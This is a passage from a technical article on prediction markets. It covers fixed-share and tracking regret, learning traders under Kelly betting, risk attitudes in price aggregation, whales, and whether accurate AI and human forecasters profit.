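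Switches between some pairs of traders can be more likely than others. *Adaptive time series forecasting with markovian variance switching* (2024) describes Markov-Hedge, a general version in which each possible switch has its own probability. In a market, each trader would then split its payment among particular recipients in fixed proportions. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) suggests a use for unequal probabilities when the experts are copies of one model with different parameter values, since a switch to a nearby value is more likely than a jump to a distant one. For example, if the chance of an event drifts slowly, a trader who believes it is 0.5 might pay only those who believe it is 0.4 or 0.6.

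### The cost of following the best sequence

Tracking regret is the forecaster's total loss minus the loss of the best sequence of experts with a given number of switches, k. The Bayesian reading gives a bound on it immediately: the logarithm of 1 over the sequence's prior weight. A sequence with k switches in T rounds has a prior weight of

(1/n) × (α/(n − 1))^k × (1 − α)^(T − 1 − k).

The bound is lowest when α = k/(T − 1), the actual frequency of switches. It is then

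ln n + k ln(n − 1) + (T − 1)H(k/(T − 1)),

where H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x). The first two terms are the cost of not knowing which traders to follow, and the last is the cost of not knowing when to switch. With ten traders, 1,000 rounds and five switches, they come to 2.3, 11.0 and 31.5, a total of 44.8. Each switch therefore costs about 8.5, mostly for its timing.

Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, derive almost the same bound and describe it as essentially Herbster and Warmuth's. They write it in terms of the levy, τ, so (k + 1) ln n replaces the first two terms. Setting τ itself to k/(T − 1) gives a bound of 45.3, slightly more than 44.8, because some of the levy goes back to the trader who paid it.

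Little of this extra loss comes from the method. A forecaster who knew there would be exactly five switches and weighted every such sequence equally would still have a bound of 43.0.

In the opening example, the best sequence follows A for 100 rounds and C for the next 332. The full Kelly market loses 83.6 more than this sequence. With α set to 1/431, fixed share would lose at most 8.9 more than the sequence.

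The argument also applies to other losses with Hedge's update. For squared loss with Vovk's forecast and a learning rate of 2, the bound of 44.8 halves to 22.4. For arbitrary losses between 0 and 1, the best learning rate gives a bound of about 150, compared with 34 against a single expert. Herbster and Warmuth also have a version for losses of at most 1 per round. Its extra loss depends on the best sequence's total loss instead of the number of rounds, so the guarantee is much better when some sequence makes very few mistakes.

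### Choosing the rate

All of these figures assume a good value of α, and nobody knows in advance how often the best trader will change. A wrong value adds

(T − 1) D(k/(T − 1)‖α)

to the bound, where D is the KL divergence between two coins with those chances of heads. If switches keep happening at the same frequency, this grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* lists as one of the two drawbacks of fixed share.

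In the example with ten traders, a levy of 10 per cent makes α 0.09, about 18 times too high, and raises the bound from 44.8 to 119. An α of 0.0001, 50 times too low, raises it only to 59. When changes are rare, a levy that is too small does much less harm than one that is too large, because it does harm only when the best trader changes, while a levy that is too large does harm in every round.

The forecaster can also learn α. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* shows that the extra loss from doing so is no more than the extra loss from learning the bias of a coin, where each round with a switch counts as heads. With the prior that Cover and Ordentlich use for two assets, this extra loss is at most 4.1 over 1,000 rounds, which would raise the bound to 48.9. Learning α also takes more memory, because the evidence about α depends on the number of switches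 so far, and the forecaster needs a separate weight for every combination of that number and the current expert. Bousquet's method stores a quantity of numbers proportional to nT, whereas fixed share stores n.

Another remedy is to reduce the levy over time. If the assumed chance of a switch after round t is 1/(t + 1), the bound becomes ln n + k ln(n − 1) + ln T + k ln(T − 1), or 54.7 in the example, and the forecaster doesn't need to know T or k. This suits a series in which changes become rarer. If changes continue at a constant rate, the levy eventually becomes much too small. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* considers several other models of when switches happen, including one for changes that come in clusters.

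### Returning to earlier winners

Fixed share gives no advantage to traders who have been the best predictor before. If A is the best forecaster in summer and C in winter, C gets no more help from the levy than a trader who has never been right, so the market has to identify C again each year. Yoav Freund posed the general problem, in which the best expert switches back and forth within a small pool of m experts out of a much larger number n.

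Bousquet and Warmuth solve this problem by dividing the levy in proportion to past wealth shares instead of equally. In the simplest version, each trader receives money in proportion to their average wealth share over all earlier rounds, including the equal shares at the start. This prevents a trader who was once rich from ever becoming very poor again.

For this version, one of their theorems implies a bound of

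m ln n + k ln(T − 1) + (T − 1)H(k/(T − 1)).

The bound now includes ln n once for each member of the pool instead of once for each switch. But each switch also adds up to ln(T − 1), because the forecaster has to go back to the right moment in the past. For 1,000 rounds with 50 switches among three of a million experts, the bound is 585, compared with 903 for fixed share. With only ten experts, the bounds are 551 and 311, so fixed share has the better guarantee. Remembering past winners is therefore most useful when there are very many experts.

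The main version distributes the levy according to past shares, weighting the shares from d rounds ago in proportion to 1/d. Switching back to an earlier best expert therefore adds less loss if that expert was the best recently. This version needs a record of all past shares, though a good approximation stores only about n ln t numbers after t rounds. The simpler version needs only the running average.

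A market can also do this without transfers between traders. Each trader keeps some money in reserve and bets the rest as a full Kelly trader would. After every event, the trader moves a small fixed fraction of the betting money into the reserve and a small fixed fraction of the reserve back into the betting money. A trader who was right for a long time then has savings that later losses can deplete only gradually, and soon has money to bet with when conditions favour them again.

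This is again exact Bayesian updating, with hypotheses that are "asleep" in some rounds. Each hypothesis specifies one trader and a timetable for when it is awake. When awake, it makes the same forecast as that trader. When asleep, it matches the market price, so its weight does not change. Three hypotheses with complementary timetables can cover all 1,000 rounds of the example. Adding up the market's maximum loss relative to each gives a bound of about 476 when the two fractions are well chosen. This total counts the timing of each switch twice, once for the hypothesis that falls asleep and once for the one that wakes.

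### Switching between investments

The same update works for portfolios. Cover's universal portfolio competes with investors who keep a fixed proportion of their wealth in each stock, but the best fixed proportions may do far worse than moving from one stock to another at the right time.

Suppose the first of two stocks rises by 10 per cent a month for 50 months while the second stays flat, and then they swap roles for another 50 months. Holding either one throughout multiplies wealth by 117. Keeping half in each, which is the best fixed split, multiplies it by 131. Switching from the first to the second after 50 months multiplies it by nearly 13,800.

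Suppose half the money starts with a manager who holds only the first stock and half with one who holds only the second, and each manager sends 1/99 of their wealth to the other every month. The combined fund grows by a factor of about 740. This is far less than a perfectly timed switch would have earned, but more than five times what any fixed proportions could have earned. The transfers that produce this gain require small purchases of the stock that has been doing worse, so commissions would reduce it. The example also favours the method because it has long trends and a single reversal.

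### Whether anything in a real market acts as a levy

Outside income breaks the equality between wealth shares and the posterior weights of individual traders, but if everyone receives the same amount, wealth shares follow the fixed-share update, as they do under a levy. Suppose that after each event the traders together receive new money equal to a fraction y of their total wealth, divided equally. Trader i's new share is (w̃_i + y/n)/(1 + y), the same as under a levy of τ = y/(1 + y). An income of one ninth of total wealth therefore has the same effect on prices as a levy of 10 per cent.

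Turnover of traders is another candidate. Bouchaud and Farmer (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, model an economy in which people with logarithmic utility bet every week on a binary public signal. The price and the survivors' wealth follow the same formulas as in a full Kelly market. About one person in 2,600 dies each week, which gives a life expectancy of 50 years. A newborn with a random belief replaces each person who dies.

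Newborns inherit nothing, because people in this economy know that they may die and buy only contracts that pay if they are still alive. These cost slightly less than contracts that pay either way. Each newborn starts with H, the present value of a lifetime's income, which is the same for everyone.

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality*, a comment on the model, Toda (2026) points out that average wealth is always exactly H among both survivors and newborns. Deaths are independent of wealth and opinions, so in a large population the traders holding each opinion lose about 1/2,600 of their combined wealth to deaths every week. Newborns bring in the same total, spread over random opinions. In aggregate, turnover therefore acts as a levy of about 2 per cent a year, except that a few people lose everything instead of everyone paying a little.

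That rate would suit a market whose best forecaster changes about once in 50 years. The probability of the signal moves much faster, typically by about 0.07 in a year when it is near 0.5. Bouchaud and Farmer find that the price is within 1 per cent of the true probability much of the time, but that the gap sometimes exceeds 15 per cent. The people with the most accurate beliefs often die before they can profit from them, and the richest are those whose bold bets happened to succeed.

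The new opinions do not last either. Each week everyone moves their belief about 2 per cent of the way towards the latest signal, so any two people who see the same signals come to agree. Toda finds that by the age of five, beliefs in the simulated economy match to about three decimal places. Fixed share needs experts who remain different, because the levy is meant to keep money behind forecasts that are wrong now but may be right later. In this economy, the money given to a newborn soon backs the same forecast as everyone else's.

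Toda also shows that turnover evens out wealth much less than the original results suggested. Bouchaud and Farmer reported a Gini coefficient of 0.7, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything. But their program first averaged the wealth of the successive people in each position over 250 dates spread across 300 years, which hides most of the inequality at any one time. On the last date of the same simulation, the coefficient is 0.883, and the median person has about 0.5 per cent of average wealth instead of 39 per cent.

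An explicit tax would be closer to Herbster and Warmuth's method. Bouchaud and Farmer suggest redistributing a small fraction of everyone's wealth each period, and argue that this would bring the price closer to the true probability. Their argument relies on a formula for the distribution of wealth among the very rich. Toda objects that the formula describes a different process, in which a person's returns do not depend on their wealth and are repeatedly redrawn. The objection is sound, but the immediate effect of the tax doesn't depend on the formula. If everyone pays a fraction τ of their wealth and receives an equal share of the proceeds, the price moves from q to (1 − τ)q + τp̄, where p̄ is the unweighted average of everyone's beliefs. This economy assumes that public opinion generates the signal, so p̄ is the true probability and the tax reduces the error by a fraction τ.

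Most events that people bet on do not depend on the average opinion in this way. For an election or a football match, a levy still moves the price towards the plain average. This improves the forecast only if the plain average is more accurate than the wealth-weighted one, or if the traders who have been right so far are about to be wrong.

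## Markets whose traders are themselves learning

In most examples so far, the traders held fixed beliefs, and the market learned by moving money between them. Traders can also learn from results. A trader might be a Bayesian with a short list of models, a program running an online learning algorithm, or someone who remembers only the last few events. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies which kinds of learner keep their money when they bet against one another.

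The setting is the repeated market of full Kelly traders, with a contract on each of S possible outcomes. The outcomes are independent draws from fixed true probabilities p*, which the traders may or may not know. A trader survives if their wealth share stays above some positive level in the long run, and vanishes if it goes to zero.

### Wealth ratios and regret

Each result multiplies the ratio of two Kelly traders' wealth by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, whatever the price. Over T rounds this gives

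ln(w_i/w_j) = L_j − L_i + c,

where L_i is trader i's total log loss and c is the logarithm of the starting ratio.

Regret here compares a trader with the best fixed set of probabilities in hindsight, which is the set of frequencies with which the outcomes actually occurred. If the total log loss of those frequencies is L*, trader i's regret is R_i = L_i − L*. The benchmark L* is the same for both traders, so it cancels too:

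ln(w_i/w_j) = R_j − R_i + c.

This identity holds exactly after any number of rounds and for any sequence of results, so a trader survives only if their regret stays within a constant of every rival's.

That is much stricter than the usual standard in online learning, where an algorithm succeeds if its regret per round goes to zero. If one learner's regret grows like ln T and another's like 2 ln T, both meet the usual standard, but the second loses all its money to the first.

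### What it costs to learn the truth

Even a trader who knows p* has some regret, because the observed frequencies always fit the results at least as well as the true probabilities do. If outcome k occurs n_k times, this trader's regret is T times the KL divergence between the observed frequencies and p*, which is approximately

½ Σ (n_k − Tp*_k)²/(Tp*_k).

The expected value of (n_k − Tp*_k)² is the variance of the count, Tp*_k(1 − p*_k), so expected regret is about ½ Σ (1 − p*_k), or (S − 1)/2. For example, if a fair coin lands heads 55 times in 100 tosses, someone who forecast 0.5 throughout has a regret of 0.50. Expected regret does not keep growing with the number of rounds, and no trader can expect to do better without knowing the future.

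If a Bayesian trader has a finite list of models that includes the true one, their regret exceeds that of a trader who knew the true model from the beginning by at most a constant. By the usual bound for Bayesian mixtures, this constant is ln(1/h), where h is the prior weight of the true model.

Easley and colleagues simulated two such Bayesians betting on an event with a true probability of 0.7. One had three models, which put the probability at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the other had a fourth that put it at 0.5. They started with equal wealth, and each gave its models equal prior weight. Both survived, but the one with fewer models stayed richer. A Bayesian's wealth, like that of Cover's pool of managers, is the prior-weighted average of what each model would have earned alone. Once the wrong models have lost almost everything, the first trader has a third of what the true model would have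 earned and the second has a quarter, so the first holds 4/7 of the total wealth (57 per cent). By then the two make practically the same forecasts, and the second never recovers the money it lost early on.

A trader with no list can start from a prior spread over every possible probability. The bound of ln(1/h) does not apply to such a prior, and the trader's regret grows like (d/2) ln T, where d is the number of unknown parameters. For a binary event d is 1, and the expected extra loss in round t is about 1/(2t), which adds up to roughly ½ ln T over T rounds. The trader's wealth relative to a rival with constant regret is then of order 1/√T, or 1/100 after 10,000 rounds. With a uniform prior and an event that occurs in exactly 70 per cent of the rounds, the trader's wealth relative to that of a trader who always believed 0.7 is 1/87 after 10,000 rounds and about 1/870 after a million.

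The penalty rises quickly with the number of outcomes. With ten outcomes, d is 9 and the ratio after 10,000 rounds is of order 10⁻¹⁸. Blume and Easley (2006) had already found in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, without using regret, that a market with a full set of contracts selects among Bayesians by the size of their parameter space, provided their priors include the truth. They also show that this result may fail if some contracts are missing.

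Bayesians also drive out learners that use UCB (upper confidence bound), a rule that tries one option at a time and favours those with a good record or few trials. UCB never stops trying bad options, so its regret keeps growing. In another of Easley and colleagues' simulations, a Bayesian with the models 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 drove out a UCB learner choosing among the same three. When two UCB learners competed, one with three models and one with four, neither had a lasting advantage, because their continuing random choices outweighed the early difference.

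### When the truth is missing from the list

The results reverse if none of the Bayesian's models is true. The posterior settles on the model nearest the truth, p′, and the Bayesian then loses D(p*‖p′) per round relative to a trader who knows the true distribution, p*. The Bayesian's regret therefore grows in proportion to T, and any rival whose regret grows more slowly eventually takes all the wealth.

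The time this takes depends on the size of the error and how fast the rival learns. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and the Bayesian has already settled on 0.6 or 0.51. The table gives the approximate number of rounds before a rival with equal starting wealth catches up.

| Rival's regret, beyond that of a trader who knows the truth | Bayesian believes 0.6 | Bayesian believes 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
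| Constant, at ln 3 | 54 | 5,500 |
| ½ ln T | 117 | 25,000 |
| √T | 2,400 | 25 million |

For an error of ε, Easley and colleagues bound these times by multiples of 1/ε², 1/ε³ and 1/ε⁴. The second bound is loose, since the time grows like (1/ε²) ln(1/ε). A Bayesian who is wrong by one percentage point can therefore stay rich for a very long time if the other traders learn slowly.

In the simulation of this case, the true probability was 0.7. The Bayesian considered 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, while the UCB learner chose among 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. They started with equal wealth and traded for a million rounds. During the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held at least half the wealth about half of the time. In the second half, the UCB learner held almost all the wealth almost all of the time.

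By believing 0.8, the Bayesian loses about 2.8 per cent of their wealth per round relative to a trader who believes the true value. They could keep up with the UCB learner for thousands of rounds only because UCB was wasting so much money on bad options. A trader with a uniform prior would typically overtake someone who believed 0.8 after about 50 rounds and, unlike the UCB learner, would not need to have the true value on a list.

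### Small errors in updating

A Bayesian can also fail with the true model on the list. Suppose there are two models, and let z be the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true one. Bayes' rule adds the evidence from each result, ℓ, to give z + ℓ. Easley and colleagues consider a learner with a "trembling hand" who moves instead to

(1 − η_t)z + (1 + η_t)ℓ,

where η_t is equally likely to be η or −η. The errors average out to zero, but their effects multiply. After one error in each direction, only (1 − η)(1 + η) = 1 − η² of the old evidence remains. Old evidence therefore fades away, the odds never settle, and regret grows in proportion to T. The same arithmetic ruins the gambler who bets too much on favourable odds.

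The theorem holds for any η above zero, and Easley and colleagues conclude that even tiny errors break Bayesian learning. For small errors, this is true only over extremely long periods. Consider the case of a fair coin and a wrong model that gives heads a probability of 0.6. If z is treated as changing continuously, a learner with η = 0.1 favours the wrong model in about 4 per cent of rounds, while one with η = 0.01 does so less than once in a trillion rounds. The second learner's regret does grow linearly, but too slowly for anyone to detect, so an error this small is a much less serious problem than a missing model.

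### Narrow and wide priors

When Bayesians compete with no-regret learners, the main difference between them is the width of their priors. As Easley and colleagues point out, exponential weighting over all possible distributions, a standard no-regret algorithm, is Bayesian updating from a uniform prior. A trader whose prior covers only a short list of distributions wins if the list contains the true one, and otherwise loses to the trader with the wide prior.

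To get the benefits of both, they propose that a trader bet as a Bayesian with a short list while simulating a no-regret algorithm, and switch permanently to the algorithm if the Bayesian's total loss exceeds the algorithm's by more than a threshold. The threshold has to be high enough that bad luck rarely triggers a switch, so it grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds. If the list contains the truth, the chance of switching within T rounds is at most 1/T and expected regret stays constant. If the list does not contain the truth, regret is at most of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

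That threshold is far too high if the aim is to preserve wealth. Under the formula, the Bayesian who considers 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 and plans for a million rounds would switch after about 560,000. By then the gap in total log loss would be nearly 16,000, and the trader would have almost no money compared with someone who had used the algorithm throughout.

Dividing the money at the start, as with the trader who learned how far to trust their own judgement, adds much less regret. Giving half to the short-list Bayesian and half to a trader with a uniform prior adds at most 0.69 to the better trader's regret, for every sequence of results, and needs no threshold.

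The other proposal, for true probabilities that sometimes change, works better. After each round t, the learner applies Bayes' rule, adds 1/t² to the weight of every model and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is fixed share, except that the fraction of weight redistributed shrinks over time. Because the sum of 1/t² is finite, the redistribution adds a bounded amount of regret when nothing changes, at most about 3.1 with three models. After a change, every model still has a weight of at least about 1/(Kt²), where K is the number of models, so regret grows only with the logarithm of time.

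The modified update can lose much less than ordinary Bayesian updating. If an event's probability switches from 0.75 to 0.25 after 200 rounds, a Bayesian with those two models loses about 110 in log loss before favoring the 0.25 model, compared with about 11 for the modified update.

### How much of the past to use

*From zero-intelligence to Bayesian learning* (Giachini, Mousavi and Ottaviani, 2024) varies how much data the traders use. Each full Kelly trader has two models, one drawn at random from below the true probability and one from above it. The trader gives the models equal weight at the start and applies Bayes' rule only to the last n results. With n = 0, the trader's estimate is always the midpoint of the two models, and with no limit on n, the trader is an ordinary Bayesian.

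The researchers measured the market's accuracy by the average KL divergence between its prices and the true probability. In the long run this equals the average divergence of the most accurate trader, so they calculated every trader's average and took the lowest, without simulating trades. They used a true probability of 0.5, markets of 50, 100 and 150 traders, 10,000 rounds, and 250 runs with newly drawn models.

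Accuracy followed a U shape, highest when traders used no data or all of it, with no significant difference between the two, and lowest when they used about the last ten results. Giachini and colleagues treat n as a measure of individual rationality, so in their terms a moderately rational population produces less accurate prices than one that learns nothing.

The reason is that the market needs only one good trader, and some kinds of good trader are rarer than others. With n = 0, a trader is within 0.01 of the truth if the midpoint of their two models is, which has a chance of about 8 per cent. A Bayesian needs only one of the two models to be that close, which has a chance of about 4 per cent. A market of 50 traders will probably have several good traders of either kind. A trader who remembers ten results keeps swinging between the models, so both must be fairly close to the truth, and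 few traders have two such models. This disadvantage shrinks as the number of traders grows.

The U shape at 0.5 is convincing, but the findings for other probabilities are less so. A memory of about five results was the least accurate when the true probability was 0.8, compared with between 10 and 20 when it was 0.2. The U shape also held at 0.05 but not at 0.95. Swapping the names "occurs" and "does not occur" turns a market with a true probability of 0.2 into one with 0.8 and changes nothing else in the model. The two markets should behave the same apart from chance, so there may be an error in the calculations.

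The measure also leaves out the loss incurred while the market finds the best trader, which could be as much as 0.0005 per round with 150 traders over 10,000 rounds. The success of traders who ignore all data depends on each having one model above the truth and one below it. If both models were too high, their midpoint would be worse than the lower one.

There is also no general rule for how traders should learn when all their models are wrong. Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani compared four ways of learning in two such cases in *Market selection and learning under model misspecification* and found them difficult to rank. However, Massari (2025) proves in *Under-reaction* that a trader who under-reacts to evidence never loses everything to a Bayesian with the same information.

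### What a wealth share measures when traders learn

In a market of learners, each result affects the price by changing the traders' beliefs and by moving money between them. This doesn't count the same evidence twice, because a trader's forecast for a round uses only earlier results, and the money then moves according to how good that forecast was. The product of the probabilities that a trader gave to each result is the probability that their method of learning gave to the whole sequence. The trader's wealth share is therefore the posterior weight of the method, and the bound on the market's loss relative to each trader still holds.

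If all the traders are Bayesians, the two levels of learning combine into one. Let h_ik be the prior weight that trader i gives to model k. The market price is then the forecast of a single Bayesian whose prior weight on model k is Σ w_i h_ik. For the two Bayesians with three and four models, that weight is 7/24 for each of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and 1/8 for 0.5.

When traders forget data or make errors in updating, the market's learning stays separate from the traders' own. Money still moves between traders by Bayes' rule, but this only changes the weight of whole traders and cannot pick out the best model within one. If a trader remembers only ten results, even a perfect model on their list never gains lasting weight, because they keep discarding the evidence for it.

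A trader's share of the wealth also depends on their whole record, so it can be a poor guide to the quality of their current forecasts. After 10,000 rounds, the trader with the uniform prior has about 1/87 as much money as a rival who always knew the true probability, but the trader's forecast is typically within about 0.005 of it. The two Bayesians hold 57 and 43 per cent of the wealth but make almost identical forecasts, so the price would barely change if either held all the money.

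## What prices in real prediction markets aggregate

Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, two of the largest prediction markets, don't have to stake the Kelly amount. If they choose their stakes another way, the price aggregates their beliefs differently, and each result moves money between them differently.

### Attitudes to risk and the form of the average

When traders bet full Kelly, the market price is the wealth-weighted arithmetic average of their beliefs, because each trader's demand is proportional to p − q, the difference between the trader's belief and the price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) add in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that if wealth is unrelated to belief, the price is the traders' mean belief.

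Demand is different under constant absolute risk aversion. Such a trader's utility from wealth W is −e^(−aW), where a measures aversion to risk. With x contracts bought at a price of q, expected utility is

−p e^(−a(W + x(1 − q))) − (1 − p) e^(−a(W − xq)).

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

x = (1/a)[ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))].

Demand now depends on the gap between the log odds of the trader's belief and those of the price, and no longer on wealth. When purchases equal sales, the price's log odds are the average of the traders' log odds, each weighted by 1/a. This is the geometric average that Pennock and Wellman found.

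A risk-neutral trader, who cares only about expected profit, spends their whole budget on whichever contract looks too cheap. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, derives the resulting price. If a contract on the event costs q and the traders have a total of 1 to spend, they end up with one contract on each side, so they must have spent q on the event. Traders who think the event's probability is above q therefore hold a fraction q of the money. At a price of 0.33, for example, a third of the money belongs to traders with higher beliefs and two thirds to traders with lower ones. The price is then the 67th percentile of beliefs, weighted by money, rather than their average.

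The table gives the price under each rule when traders have equal wealth and equal aversion to risk.

| Traders' beliefs | Full Kelly | Constant absolute risk aversion | Risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.227 |
| Spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.250 |
| Half at 0.5, half at 0.9 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.500 |

If traders are risk-neutral, an observer who sees only the price q can infer little about the mean belief. The mean is highest, at 2q − q², if every trader whose belief is above the price is certain of the event and all other beliefs are just below the price. It is lowest, at q², if the beliefs above the price are only just above it and the other traders think the event impossible. In October 2002, a contract on Saddam Hussein losing power by the following June traded at 0.75. On Manski's assumptions, the mean belief could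 have been anything from 0.56 to 0.94. If budgets vary with beliefs, the same limits apply to the budget-weighted mean.

Manski also shows that the price stays the same if traders move their beliefs part of the way towards it, by different fractions, as long as their budgets are unrelated to their beliefs and fractions. This is because a risk-neutral trader bets everything however small the gap between belief and price. But among fractional Kelly traders, those who trust their own beliefs more have more effect on the price.

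Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that risk neutrality is the extreme case. They calculated prices for a range of utility functions, with beliefs spread evenly over 10 percentage points. The price was typically within one point of the mean belief, although the gap was larger for risk-neutral traders. Doubling the spread widened the gaps, but they stayed small for ordinary levels of risk aversion. The price and the mean belief generally agree very closely when the price is between 0.20 and 0.80, and they agree exactly when beliefs are symmetric around 0.5. Traders who are less averse to risk than a Kelly trader push the price towards 0.5, and those who are more averse push it towards 0 or 1.

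The price is close to the mean because nearly all the demand curves are almost straight when a trader's belief is within 10 to 20 points of the price. The reply is therefore convincing when traders roughly agree, but not when they are polarised, as in the last row of the table.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also examined the 2004 US presidential election. On its eve, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at 0.55, and polls found that 62 per cent of people thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. The researchers fitted several distributions of belief to these two facts, under several utility functions, and the mean belief was close to 0.55 each time. This is weak support, because it assumes that traders believed what the public believed, and because the rules differ least at prices near 0.5.

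### Risk-neutral traders in a repeated market

Even if the price is close to the mean belief today, wealth may not move by Bayes' rule afterwards. Suppose A, B and C are risk-neutral, start with equal wealth, and assign the event probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The price is 0.50, as it was for Kelly traders. A bets everything on the event and C bets everything against it. B expects no profit from either contract, so the market clears with B holding equal numbers of both.

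If the event occurs, A's money doubles, B's is unchanged and C loses everything, so their shares become 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The next price is 2/3, because A holds two thirds of the money and is the only trader whose belief is above that price. Bayes' rule gives 0.62.

B now thinks the event is overpriced and bets everything against it. If the event occurs again, A ends up with all the money and the price stays at 0.8. If it does not, B ends up with all the money and the price stays at 0.5. In the Kelly market, by comparison, two occurrences leave A with 69 per cent of the wealth and B with 27 per cent.

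C can never return, however good their forecasts are. If the event occurs only once, the price settles at 0.5, where its loss in each round is 0.47 higher than that of C's forecast. In a Kelly market, the total loss could never have exceeded C's by more than 1.10.

Few people really bet everything on one contract, but regular overbetting can lead to the same result more slowly.

### Plain averages and very large traders

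The usual evidence for the wisdom of crowds does not depend on money moving to good forecasters. Reeves and Pennock, in *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, describe the 2004 season of ProbabilitySports, the forecasting contest that Beygelzimer and colleagues cite. The 2,231 players gave probabilities for American football games and received scores based on squared loss. Only six outscored the average of all the players' forecasts.

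Most of the benefit of combining opinions came from the first few. The average player scored well below zero. The average pair scored higher but still below zero, and random groups of three or more scored above zero on average. Only 5 per cent of players beat the average group of ten.

The arithmetic average also beat the geometric average and every average of odds that Reeves and Pennock tried, whatever the size of the group. This favours the form of average that Kelly traders produce. However, Reeves and Pennock found some evidence that an average based on odds works better for a group of only the best forecasters, and a Kelly market eventually puts most of its weight on such a group.

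Nobody traded in this contest, and every entry counted equally. If a plain average can be this accurate, accurate prices in a real market are not evidence that the market has come to give more weight to better forecasters.

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, point out that much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from markets with strict limits on how much one person could bet. PredictIt's limit, for instance, was $3,500 per market as of 2025. Such a limit stops successful traders from betting more as they grow richer, so it blocks the process by which a Kelly market learns.

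Newer platforms let some traders take positions worth millions of dollars. In 2024, Polymarket identified a French trader who had bet $45 million on a Donald Trump victory, temporarily pushing up its price.

Smart and colleagues simulated a market with 100 well-informed bettors and one very rich trader, a "whale", who always valued the contract at 0.6 when its expected true value was 0.5. The other bettors received noisy signals of the true value and revised their valuations as they traded. Over 100 runs at each level of wealth, the whale needed about 40 per cent of all the capital, or 67 times as much as the average bettor, to cause a meaningful error in the price.

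The threshold depends on how wrong the whale is. Smart and colleagues show that, once the price settles, its error equals the whale's share of capital times the error in the whale's valuation. This follows from the price being a wealth-weighted average of the traders' valuations. With 40 per cent of the capital and an error of 0.1, the whale moves the price by 0.04. A whale who valued the contract at 0.9, an error of 0.4, could move the price as far with 10 per cent of the capital.

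Well-informed bettors in the simulation profited from the whale's mistake, which shifted money towards them, but this correction can be slow. If the whale were a full Kelly trader who believed 0.6, and everyone else correctly believed 0.5, the whale's share of the wealth would take about 88 settled events to fall from 40 to 10 per cent. National elections are too rare to reduce the whale's share this way.

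Copying the price can also slow the recovery. Smart and colleagues had bettors blend their own valuations with the current price in a market where the whale held 30 per cent of the capital. Giving the price a small or moderate weight made little difference, but when bettors relied on it entirely, the price oscillated and its error shrank more slowly.

### Profit without accuracy

Traders in real markets do not always profit from being accurate, which is the main objection to reading prices as Bayesian forecasts. A trader's wealth can serve as a posterior weight only if better forecasters gain money from worse ones.

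*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) reports several signs that good forecasters often don't make money. It cites Joshua Della Vedova's *Who profits from prediction markets?: Execution, not information* (2026) for the finding that forecasters who beat the market on average routinely fail to profit from it. It also describes a leaderboard that turned AI models' forecasts into trades. Every model lost money, although several had better scores than the market.

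Their theory separates the sources of profit. Suppose a forecaster buys 2(p − q) contracts on an event whose true probability is p*. The expected profit is

2(p − q)(p* − q) = [(p* − q)² − (p* − p)²] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage over the price in expected squared loss. The last term is a gain from disagreeing with the price, whether or not the forecaster is more accurate. In a real market, the forecaster must also subtract the cost of pushing the price up while buying.

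In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the true probability is 0.6, the price is 0.5 and the forecaster believes 0.9. The forecaster is less accurate than the price by 0.08 in squared loss but gains 0.16 from disagreeing with it, so the expected profit is 0.08. Someone who repeatedly made bets of this size would grow richer while forecasting worse than the market.

A full Kelly trader with the same belief would lose money in the long run. They would stake 80 per cent of their wealth each time. Their expected wealth would rise by 16 per cent a bet, but the logarithm of their wealth would fall by 0.29 on average, because their log loss is that much higher than the price's. Whether a trader can profit while being less accurate than the price therefore depends on how much they stake.

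Gu and colleagues also give an example in which Kelly betting loses money for a forecaster who is more accurate than the market by squared loss. Three outcomes have true probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The market prices them at 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, while the forecaster assigns them probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. A Kelly bet on these beliefs loses 28 per cent of the forecaster's wealth on average. By log loss, however, the forecaster is much less accurate than the market, with an expected loss of 2.73 against 2.09, because they gave the most likely outcome only 0.04. Two reasonable measures of accuracy can therefore disagree, but the example does not show Kelly traders losing money despite being more accurate by log loss.

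The paper's main theorem covers all proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score for reporting what they believe. Each rule has a matching betting strategy that makes an expected profit whenever the forecaster beats the price on that score, provided the market is liquid enough. For squared loss, the strategy is to bet a stake proportional to p − q, as in the formula above. No essentially different strategy has the same guarantee.

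The researchers tested the theory on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models, each of which had forecast at least 600 resolved Kalshi and Polymarket events. They simulated trades at the recorded buying and selling prices, assuming the trades did not move those prices. With one set of instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 forecast less accurately than the market, but trading on its forecasts with the rule that matches squared loss returned 17 per cent on the money staked. The gain from disagreeing with the market was about twice the loss from being less accurate.

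The paper compares five model and prompt combinations in detail, and its figures imply that Kelly betting lost practically all the money in four of them. In the fifth, it ended with about 13 times the starting money, but the margin of error is far too wide to draw any conclusion from that.

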